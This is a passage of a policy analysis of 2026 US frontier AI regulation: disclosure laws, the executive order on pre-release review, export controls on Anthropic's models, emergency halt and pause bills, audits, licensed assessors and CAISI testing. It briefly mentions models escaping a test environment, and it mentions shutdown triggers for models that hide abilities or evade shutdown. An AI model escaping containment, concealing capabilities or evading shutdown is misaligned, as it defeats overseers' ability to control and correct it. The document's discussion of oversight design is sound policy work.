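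The index found no defined decision-making authority at xAI, so the Attorney General could argue that the company's framework fails SB 53's requirement to explain who enforces it internally. But a sentence or two might satisfy that requirement, because the statute sets no minimum level of detail.

Disclosure still has some value because customers, investors and legislators can compare xAI's framework with Anthropic's and see what is missing. But as of June 2026, that comparison had not led xAI to raise its safety practices to its competitors' level.

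New York will apply a stricter test from January 2027 by requiring frameworks "in detail," though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could. If Congress preempted the three state laws without replacing them, xAI could withdraw its framework without breaking any American frontier safety law.

Mistral, a French company, scored even lower than xAI despite the EU's stricter rules. This might suggest that mandates do little, though the institute stopped collecting evidence two months before the European Commission could fine anyone under those rules.

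### How the June 2026 executive order works

Executive Order 14409 lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who get it before the general public. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

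The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability rather than a computing threshold. The NSA can therefore change the standard without waiting for Congress, which answers the complaint that statutes quickly become outdated. But outsiders cannot check what the standard is. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would probably not be covered.

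The administration earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. The final order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that the president would have needed a statute to impose licensing lawfully, either an existing one, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress.

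A company may still find it hard to refuse. Mondaq warns that a developer that refuses could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. On 26 June, two weeks after the government used export controls against Anthropic, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

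Critics on the right and the left have concluded that the scheme is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a de facto involuntary licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached much the same view in August. Developers may also have less protection than under a licensing statute, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government. A company could not sue under it if officials held a model for longer than 30 days.

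### What the administration has declined to release

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the administration had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

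The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act and narrowed its request in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that month.

The government's letter of 30 October does reveal something about the scheme, because it came with an index of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the index lists:

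- a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May, which the government cites as its record on the framework's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a model

The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials had begun clearing partners more than a month before they finished the framework and a day before OpenAI confirmed its limited release. The government says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that its cyber office received for national security purposes. This suggests that officials were reviewing who could use particular models, as well as examining the models themselves.

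The government withheld all 60 pages. It claimed that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited business confidentiality, the privacy of internal deliberations and a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims. Some are plausible, since a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest foreign spies. The claims are harder to accept for the basic rules, such as how a company enters the process and how it can challenge a decision.

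A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that only big companies have read it and that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A smaller company may therefore have to plan a release without knowing whether the government will expect to see its model first.

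## The case for government power to approve or halt models

Disclosure laws such as California's largely let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model. Some lawmakers and advocates want a public official to have the power to block the release. A fine may punish the company afterwards, but it cannot undo a cyberattack or recover model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in November that "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." The coalition letter that ARI published in September warned senators that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

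A rule that bound every American developer would also ease the competitive pressure that led companies to weaken their promises to pause, because a cautious company would fall less far behind less careful American competitors.

Lawmakers have proposed giving the government three powers: to approve models before release, to issue emergency orders against particular models, and to impose a general pause, which would halt a whole class of AI development regardless of the evidence about any single model.

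### The June 2026 export controls

The federal government stopped two models in June 2026 without a statute written for that purpose. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company it needed export licenses for Fable 5 and for Mythos, a more restricted model. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the department acted after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a license requirement applies to a particular product. It can send such a letter without first writing a general rule.

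The restriction applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. It probably had little choice, because US rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, and an online service cannot easily check every user's citizenship. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter. In the meantime, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

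Conner and other analysts call this licensing because developers now have good reason to seek the government's consent before a major release, even though the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users. OpenAI faced no published requirement, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products. These two cases do not prove that every powerful model needs approval. Conner also points out that outsiders do not know whether the administration's unpublished framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

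Charlie Bullock objected in a LawAI commentary that the government had relied on powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and had given the affected company no due process. A fair procedure would normally tell a company which standard it had failed, show it the evidence, give it a chance to fix the problem, and have someone independent review the decision by a deadline. Export control law provides little of this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from the usual federal requirements for public comment and court review. A company can appeal to a senior official in the same department or bring a constitutional claim, but neither route would likely produce an answer within 19 days.

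Export controls were also poorly suited to the danger. They restrict foreign access, so they give the department no clear way to stop an American criminal from misusing the same model. Supporters of a halt power can therefore cite the episode as readily as critics of the administration do. Both groups want Congress to specify when the government may halt a model and what it then owes the company.

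### Approval before release

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing nine months before the export controls. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer of a covered model would have to take part and, on request, hand over its code, training data and model weights. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Energy Secretary could change that definition only if Congress approved by joint resolution.

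The bill bans a developer from releasing a covered model, including as open source, unless the developer participates in the program. The ban also covers developers that withhold material. A developer that cooperated fully could apparently release a model even if the tests went badly, because the bill sets no passing grade and gives the department no power to reject a model. The ban is therefore weaker than the "pre-market approvals" that Biometric Update says the bill would put inside an energy agency. The developer would receive a report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them.

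The program is partly meant to help design a stronger system. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. It would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) if that seemed likely to arise. The bill lists nationalization as one of those options. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

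Other proposals come closer to a true approval rule. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called in September for certification of new models, a new federal agency, and liability and criminal penalties for companies. On 3 December, Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, which would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

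The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

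OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would let the government evaluate models but not block them, so it is not a licensing system. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

These proposals have also changed the bargain over preemption. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that a company could have challenged a block in federal court. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised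 FRONTIER Act all include a power to block dangerous models, and none of them would displace stronger state laws. Their sponsors are asking Republicans who want one national standard to accept tougher federal powers than the July bill offered, with less preemption in return.

### Emergency orders against a particular model

An emergency power does not require officials to examine every release, so it needs fewer staff and causes less delay. The table compares three such powers with the Hawley–Blumenthal program. "None described" means neither the sponsors nor press accounts of the proposal mention one.

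| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training above 10^26 operations | Energy Department | Program ends after seven years | At least $1 million a day | No special procedure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control; hiding abilities or evading shutdown; 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Homeland Security Secretary | None described | Up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order | None described |
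| FRONTIER Act, July version | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations | Hearing in the department, then federal court |
| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | Commerce Secretary | None described | Civil penalties | Sponsors promise due process |

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The Homeland Security Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.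 The bill would generally cover models built with at least $100 million worth of computing power, by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such technology, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

The bill would also require companies to build the means to stop a model's operations, cut off users, suspend risky accounts and shut the system down completely. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a graduated response, in which officials could slow a model or limit access to it before ordering a full shutdown. Violations other than defying a shutdown order could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day.

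Some of the triggers would come too late to prevent the first disaster, because they require a model to have already caused deaths or damage. The triggers for hiding abilities and evading shutdown could work earlier, but they need careful drafting. Safety researchers deliberately provoke such behavior in tests, and developers should not have to fear that testing for it will get their models halted. California's definition of a critical safety incident already makes an exception for deception in such tests.

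The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. Its House text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use. This power would apply to every frontier developer, including those too small to need a safety framework. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a company could not avoid the order by distilling the model into a new one.

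Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, based on a preliminary judgment that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally have had notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the Secretary could skip both if the danger left no time. The developer could request a hearing until 11 March. If it made the request that day, the Secretary would have until 10 April to decide. The provisional order would expire on 15 April unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and renewing it would require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

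At the hearing, the developer could see the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" for it. The order would state the conditions for lifting it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. The Secretary would have to lift the order once those conditions were met or the risk had passed. Anthropic had no statutory right to any of these protections in June.

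The developer still could not challenge a provisional order in court, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary had issued a final one. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire after 45 days, a court might never rule on whether the evidence had justified it. The suspension of Anthropic's models lasted less than half that long. The bill does prevent the Secretary from issuing the same provisional order again unless the facts are materially different, and a developer that requested a hearing on the first day could get a decision by the 30th.

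The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so a Secretary could argue that any model with a material chance of causing a catastrophe qualifies. A court might hold that "imminent" requires the harm itself to be close, but Congress could settle the question by stating in the bill whether it does.

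The FRONTIER Act is also meant to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. Federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. A developer could sue to stop any other action taken for that reason. But officials might avoid this limit by giving a different reason. If the Commerce Department said it was restricting a model to keep it from foreign intelligence services, a developer would have to prove that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real motive. The limit would not apply to state officials.

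The government would also need to know when to use this power. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the bill, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. Only the largest developers would have an IVO, so for the rest the Secretary would depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and the government's own testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that private assessors can never replace the government's authority to act, because the government must be able to step in when those assessors fail.

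The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost as soon as the bill became law, while most of its other measures would wait 18 months. Hashim and colleagues regard this gap as the act's biggest problem. During those months, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model but would probably have to judge the danger without the safety standards the act tells the government to write.

### A general pause or a speed limit

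Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed going much further. Gold reported in September that Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Nobody is known to have built superintelligence, so regulators enforcing a ban would need a way to tell in advance which training run might produce it. A pause would be easier to apply, because an official could stop all training above a set amount of computing power, but it would also stop models that pose little danger.

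The main argument for a pause is that the other powers work only if officials find the danger in time. If tests cannot reliably show what a model will do, an official may have no sound basis for approving or halting it. A pause would give researchers time to improve the tests. Its supporters would have to decide what progress would justify ending the pause. Otherwise, it could become permanent because nobody could agree that AI was safe enough.

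The SAFE AI Act would allow restrictions short of a pause. CAISI could require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without people directing the work. They call the Act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development.

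A limit on capability growth would be difficult to enforce because developers measure capability with tests that become outdated, and a model's score can jump unexpectedly between training runs. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would slow development less if researchers found more efficient training methods. The rule on human oversight may be more useful than either limit, because an inspector could ask who approved an experiment and whether that person had time to understand it.

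### Mistakes and political misuse

An official with the power to halt a model may halt the wrong one, and a sudden shutdown could cause harm if hospitals or banks rely on that model. The Kill Switch Act's graduated response and the FRONTIER Act's partial restrictions both reduce that danger. For example, the Commerce Secretary could block one dangerous use or require a particular safeguard without disrupting service for most customers.

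Under an approval rule, officials may also approve a model whose dangers their tests missed. Daniel Ho of Stanford University, quoted in Biometric Update, said that "pre-deployment testing is important, but it is not enough", and urged lawmakers to combine it with reports of problems after release. A license would be particularly weak if officials could never withdraw it, so an approval rule also needs an emergency power.

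Political misuse is harder to prevent. A Commerce Secretary could threaten a company that had criticized the president, or spare one that had supported him. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must consult the official in charge of AI security but may ignore the advice, and also chooses who conducts the hearing. A court could overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but judges applying that test usually defer to an agency on technical questions.

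The bill relies partly on publicity to discourage abuse. The Secretary would have to send Congress each emergency order within three days and publish each final order, with redactions for security and trade secrets. This would clearly improve on the administration's unpublished framework. An independent hearing officer and early court review of provisional orders would give companies more protection but would slow the process somewhat.

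### Delay, large companies and foreign rivals

The objection that government review would cause delay applies mainly to approval rules. The MONITOR Act relies on IVOs to assess models, but the market for independent assessment does not yet exist, as ARI noted when it argued that the government should assess models at first. If approval depended on a handful of new organizations, developers could wait months for an appointment. The SAFE AI Act would avoid that problem by using government evaluators, though CAISI would have to hire enough of them. OpenAI's plan avoids delay by letting developers go ahead once the government's deadline has passed, but the models that are hardest to evaluate might then reach the public before their evaluations are complete.

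Approval rules can also help the companies that are already ahead. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over billions of dollars in sales, while a new one may have to pay for both before it sells anything. The Hawley–Blumenthal fine would also fall harder on small companies. At the minimum of $1 million a day, a year of violations would cost $365 million, enough to ruin a start-up but less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. According to Biometric Update, the fine would hurt even the largest companies. That might be true only if courts set fines well above the minimum, which the bill allows.

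The Kill Switch Act exempts small companies to protect them, so it would not cover one that built a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better suited to an emergency power because it covers every frontier developer but imposes no burden on a company until an official finds a specific danger.

Customers abroad may choose foreign competitors if they think Washington can switch off American models. Politico cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked diplomats in July to counter talk of a "kill switch" in American technology, after the White House had abruptly restricted new models. A published procedure with limits and appeals might reassure those customers more than the June export controls did, but it would also confirm that Washington has this power.

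American officials also have little control over developers abroad. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would bar foreign companies from releasing untested models in the American market, but the Energy Department could struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese laboratory or remove weights from a server in another country. This is a stronger objection to a general pause than to an emergency order, because a foreign rival would gain little from the 45-day suspension of one American model but could gain a great deal if every American developer stopped work for a year.

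## Whether outsiders must test models and audit developers

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that a frontier developer should test its own models for dangerous abilities. They disagree about whether anyone outside the company must check its work, and what should happen if an outsider finds a problem.

Outsiders could do three different jobs. A tester gives the model tasks and observes what it does. A compliance auditor compares the company's conduct with its own framework and with the law. An adequacy assessor judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough to control the risk. If a model could help a criminal break into a hospital's network, a tester might discover that ability. A compliance auditor might then confirm that the company had followed its framework, because the framework treats the ability as tolerable. Objecting to the framework itself would be the adequacy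 assessor's job.

Illinois will require a compliance audit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also require one and would add an adequacy assessment for the largest developers. Other federal proposals would have the government itself test models.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor of its own choosing once a year. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering compliance with the act's obligations in general. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) quotes narrower wording, under which the auditor checks compliance with the section on safety frameworks. If the narrower reading is right, the auditor would not have to check whether the company had reported its safety incidents on time.

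The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier AI, so the first auditors will probably have to work out many of them. The company must give the auditor the materials it needs, but the auditor must follow the company's security and confidentiality rules.

The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has substantially complied. The report must explain any deviations and recommend better procedures. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority to carry it out. The act does not define "internal controls" further, so auditors have considerable choice in how closely to examine them.

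Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state emergency management agency. The company decides what to remove to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any state body to the full report. The Attorney General could probably demand it during an investigation, but might need to suspect a violation first, and the evidence for that suspicion could be in the redacted text.

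A company that skips the audit or fails to publish the report can be fined. An unfavorable report has no automatic consequence; the Attorney General would have to sue over any violation the auditor found.

### The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors

The July text from the U.S. House contains a compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. It adds that the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that the developer may not make any payment depend on the result. The Commerce Department would also apparently get an unredacted copy of the published report, while Illinois officials have no explicit right to see one.

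Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO. To get a license, an organization would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The plan would cover the organization's test methods, how it would keep them current, how it would follow up on problems, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

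The IVO could request unredacted records, interview staff and examine the company's systems, including models the company used only in-house. The company could impose security rules on the IVO only if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. A compliance auditor could face tighter limits, such as a ban on taking notes or removing documents.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, which would give the company less opportunity to soften the findings before officials saw them. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. It would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, but only from the time it determined that the risk existed, so it could take three weeks to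 decide and still meet the deadline.

The IVO would weigh a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk by considering the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO expected a model to help doctors save 2,000 lives in a year, and estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would contribute to an attack killing 100,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, so the model would pass easily. If the true chance were 1 in 20, the expected toll would be 5,000 deaths and the model would fail. No existing test can measure such a probability precisely enough to determine whether the model should pass.

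This standard's second weakness is that it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. A very useful model could pass even if the company had left out a cheap safeguard that would have halved the danger. Courts in negligence cases often consider whether one more precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO recommends the corrective actions necessary to make the benefits outweigh the risk, so it might have no basis for recommending that safeguard. The Commerce Department could reduce this problem when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

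States are also considering this model. A new Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials there to study whether an IVO system would be feasible.

### A weak framework under both systems

Quarry AI, a hypothetical company, has $7 billion in revenue and has spent $15 billion on AI development over the past three years. Under its framework, a model counts as a biological danger only if it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making a pathogen. Quarry's newest model cannot do that, but it can save a trained biologist months of work. Quarry therefore releases it without special safeguards.

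An Illinois auditor would check whether Quarry had run the test in its framework and whether the responsible executive had reviewed the result. If the auditor found that Quarry had forgotten to repeat the test after a major upgrade, the report would describe the deviation, recommend a better release checklist, and probably conclude that Quarry had substantially complied. The auditor would have no duty to object that the danger threshold was far too high. Illinois law would have more effect if Quarry had promised a stricter test and then skipped it, because the Attorney General could sue over the broken promise.

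Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department's minimum requirements might rule out Quarry's threshold before any assessor reviewed it. If they did not, the IVO could still object. Suppose Quarry received the IVO's report on 1 June, recommending that it lower the threshold and block certain biological questions. Quarry would have until 15 June to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough. By 1 July, Quarry would have to send the opinion to the Commerce Department and publish a redacted copy of the report.

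Quarry could still decline to make the changes. The bill's section on IVOs would fine a company up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a deadline or making a material misrepresentation in its response, but it sets no fine for honestly rejecting the advice. The bill also requires the Commerce Department to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective action". The department might use those rules to force Quarry to act, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may apply only to them.

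| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company substantially comply? | Did the company substantially follow its framework? | Are the company's precautions adequate? |
| Who chooses the outsider | The company | The company | The company, from a licensed pool |
| How often | Every year | Every year | At least every six months |
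| Officials' access to the full report | No explicit right | Commerce Department | Commerce Department and US Attorney General |
| Effect on Quarry's weak threshold | Probably none | Probably none, unless federal minimum requirements forbid it | A finding that it is inadequate, which Quarry may reject |

If Quarry had earned $4.9 billion over the three years instead of $7 billion, it would not need an IVO. Its model would be just as dangerous, but federal checks would cover little more than the Illinois audit does, apart from the Commerce Department's minimum requirements.

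Under the July bill, officials who agreed with the IVO would have few options between publicity and an emergency halt. They could use the emergency power only if the risk was imminent, and Quarry would argue that it was not. A corrective order would fill this gap by letting an official require a particular fix by a certain date, with fines for refusal, while customers continued to use the model. The full text of Trahan's revised bill will have to specify the details of any corrective orders, especially whether an IVO's finding is enough to justify one and how a company could appeal.

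### Auditors who depend on their clients

A developer that chooses its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and Bullock expects this to happen in Illinois. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology sees the same problem in OpenAI's proposal for annual outside audits. She suggests rotating auditors or having someone other than the developer select them.

The small number of clients makes the problem worse. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". If five developers hired three IVOs, at least one would have a single client, and a dispute with that client could put the IVO out of business.

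Public companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that concealed the company's true condition. Enron collapsed the next year. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act still let companies pay their own auditors, but it barred auditors from selling them most consulting services, required the lead audit partner to change every five years, and created a public board to inspect audit firms.

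These reforms did not guarantee good audits. The board's staff found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some point. The rate for all audits may be lower, because the board chooses many of its cases for their risk. The figure also doesn't show how many auditors failed because they wanted to please their clients.

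Pollution audits provide better evidence on that question. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

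The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which mattered most. A smoke measurement is also much easier to repeat than a judgment about catastrophic risk. But the experiment shows that auditors may become much more honest when they no longer depend on the companies they inspect.

The FRONTIER Act includes something like Gujarat's repeat inspections. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, and the wording seems to allow a different IVO to do it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. But the bill would let each developer choose its own IVO and would not set up a central fund to pay IVOs.

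Supporters rely on licensing to keep IVOs honest. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, likes that the bill would license competing organizations, let them improve their methods, and allow the government to revoke a license when an organization's work fails in practice. Competition could improve the methods, but a developer may prefer the IVO that finds the fewest faults. The success of licensing would therefore depend largely on how readily the department revoked licenses. Bad accounting often comes to light when a company runs out of money, but a lenient IVO could go many years without a catastrophe that exposed its mistakes.

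Investors can sue an accounting firm that approves false accounts, but the bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The exception covers death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations might agree to assess models, since damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt any small assessor. But this immunity would leave the threat of losing its license as an IVO's main reason to be careful.

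That threat might lead IVOs to list every weakness they can think of, leaving officials to pick out the serious warnings from many minor ones. If a model that an IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, the IVO could keep its license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. In a case like Quarry's, an assessor who arrived six months after a release would learn more from notes engineers wrote the day they chose the danger threshold than from a justification the company's lawyers prepared later.

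The most direct fix would be for the Commerce Department to assign an IVO to each developer and pay it from a fee on the industry. The July bill already includes a fee on large developers to cover the cost of registration, so Congress could extend that system. However, a Commerce Secretary could misuse assignment politically by sending a harsh assessor to a disfavored company. Random selection among qualified IVOs would make that harder, but it would help little if only two or three organizations had licenses.

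### Government testing and CAISI's capacity

The government could do the assessments itself. Khan notes that governments usually use private assessors when they have too many assessments to handle directly, and there are only about five frontier companies. Government assessors might also start sooner, and they would not depend on the companies for income.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which OpenAI published on 2 June 2026, proposes mandatory testing by CAISI, starting only once the agency has enough expertise. CAISI would test a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

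This would give the public much more information than the voluntary tests do now. But developers could go ahead whenever CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, such as when three companies finished large models in the same month. Khan suggests that CAISI could instead get a limited extension when it misses a deadline. A 30-day extension would still prevent a slow agency from holding up a model indefinitely, and developers would have less reason to hope that CAISI ran out of time.

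Anthropic published a different plan eight days later. It proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, and would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The two leading American developers therefore both support mandatory testing, but they disagree about whether a model that fails can still be released.

Congress has considered both approaches. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets no standard that models must pass. The SAFE AI Act would let officials block a model's release, as would the bill that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating before their talks stalled.

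CAISI would have to recruit staff to do all of this. The June draft would have given it $100 million a year. Khan expects computing to take a fairly small part of that, because testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. Specialists and secure facilities for classified work would cost more. If CAISI spent half of the $100 million on specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, including overheads, it could employ 100 of them, or about 20 for each frontier company.

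Twenty people might be enough to test one company's major releases. They would have much more trouble if they also had to monitor its internal models around the clock, write national standards, certify private assessors and work with foreign governments. OpenAI's plan would give CAISI most of these jobs, though it recommends adding them gradually as the agency gains money and staff.

CAISI would also have to hire many of its experts from the companies it evaluates, because few other people have the necessary experience, and some of those experts would expect to return later. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan lacks specific safeguards against the resulting conflicts of interest. Congress could bar new employees from evaluating a former employer's models and require them to wait before returning to the industry.

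The companies could also influence the tests in other ways. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. The developers would also supply some of the measurements. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have most of the data. But if a developer helped choose a measure that made its own progress look slow, the government might not notice the danger in time. Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts check them, and keep the final say over what they contain.

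The time CAISI needs to prepare also matters for preemption. OpenAI's plan would displace state laws on frontier safety once a "comprehensive federal framework" was in place. Khan warns that developers could go years without working rules if Congress preempted the states before CAISI's standards and test methods existed.

Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver guardrails. Even if Congress voted soon, assessments would be slow to arrive under the July bill's timetable. If the next Congress passed the same text on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the licensing rules. If it licensed the first IVO able to take clients on 1 December 2027, very large developers would have until 1 December 2028 to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until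 the middle of 2029. A government evaluator could start with one company and expand, though it would still have to recruit staff and develop its tests.

### What a test can establish

Tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than at proving that it is safe. If a model breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network, it has that ability. If it fails, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, and a more patient criminal might get a better result.

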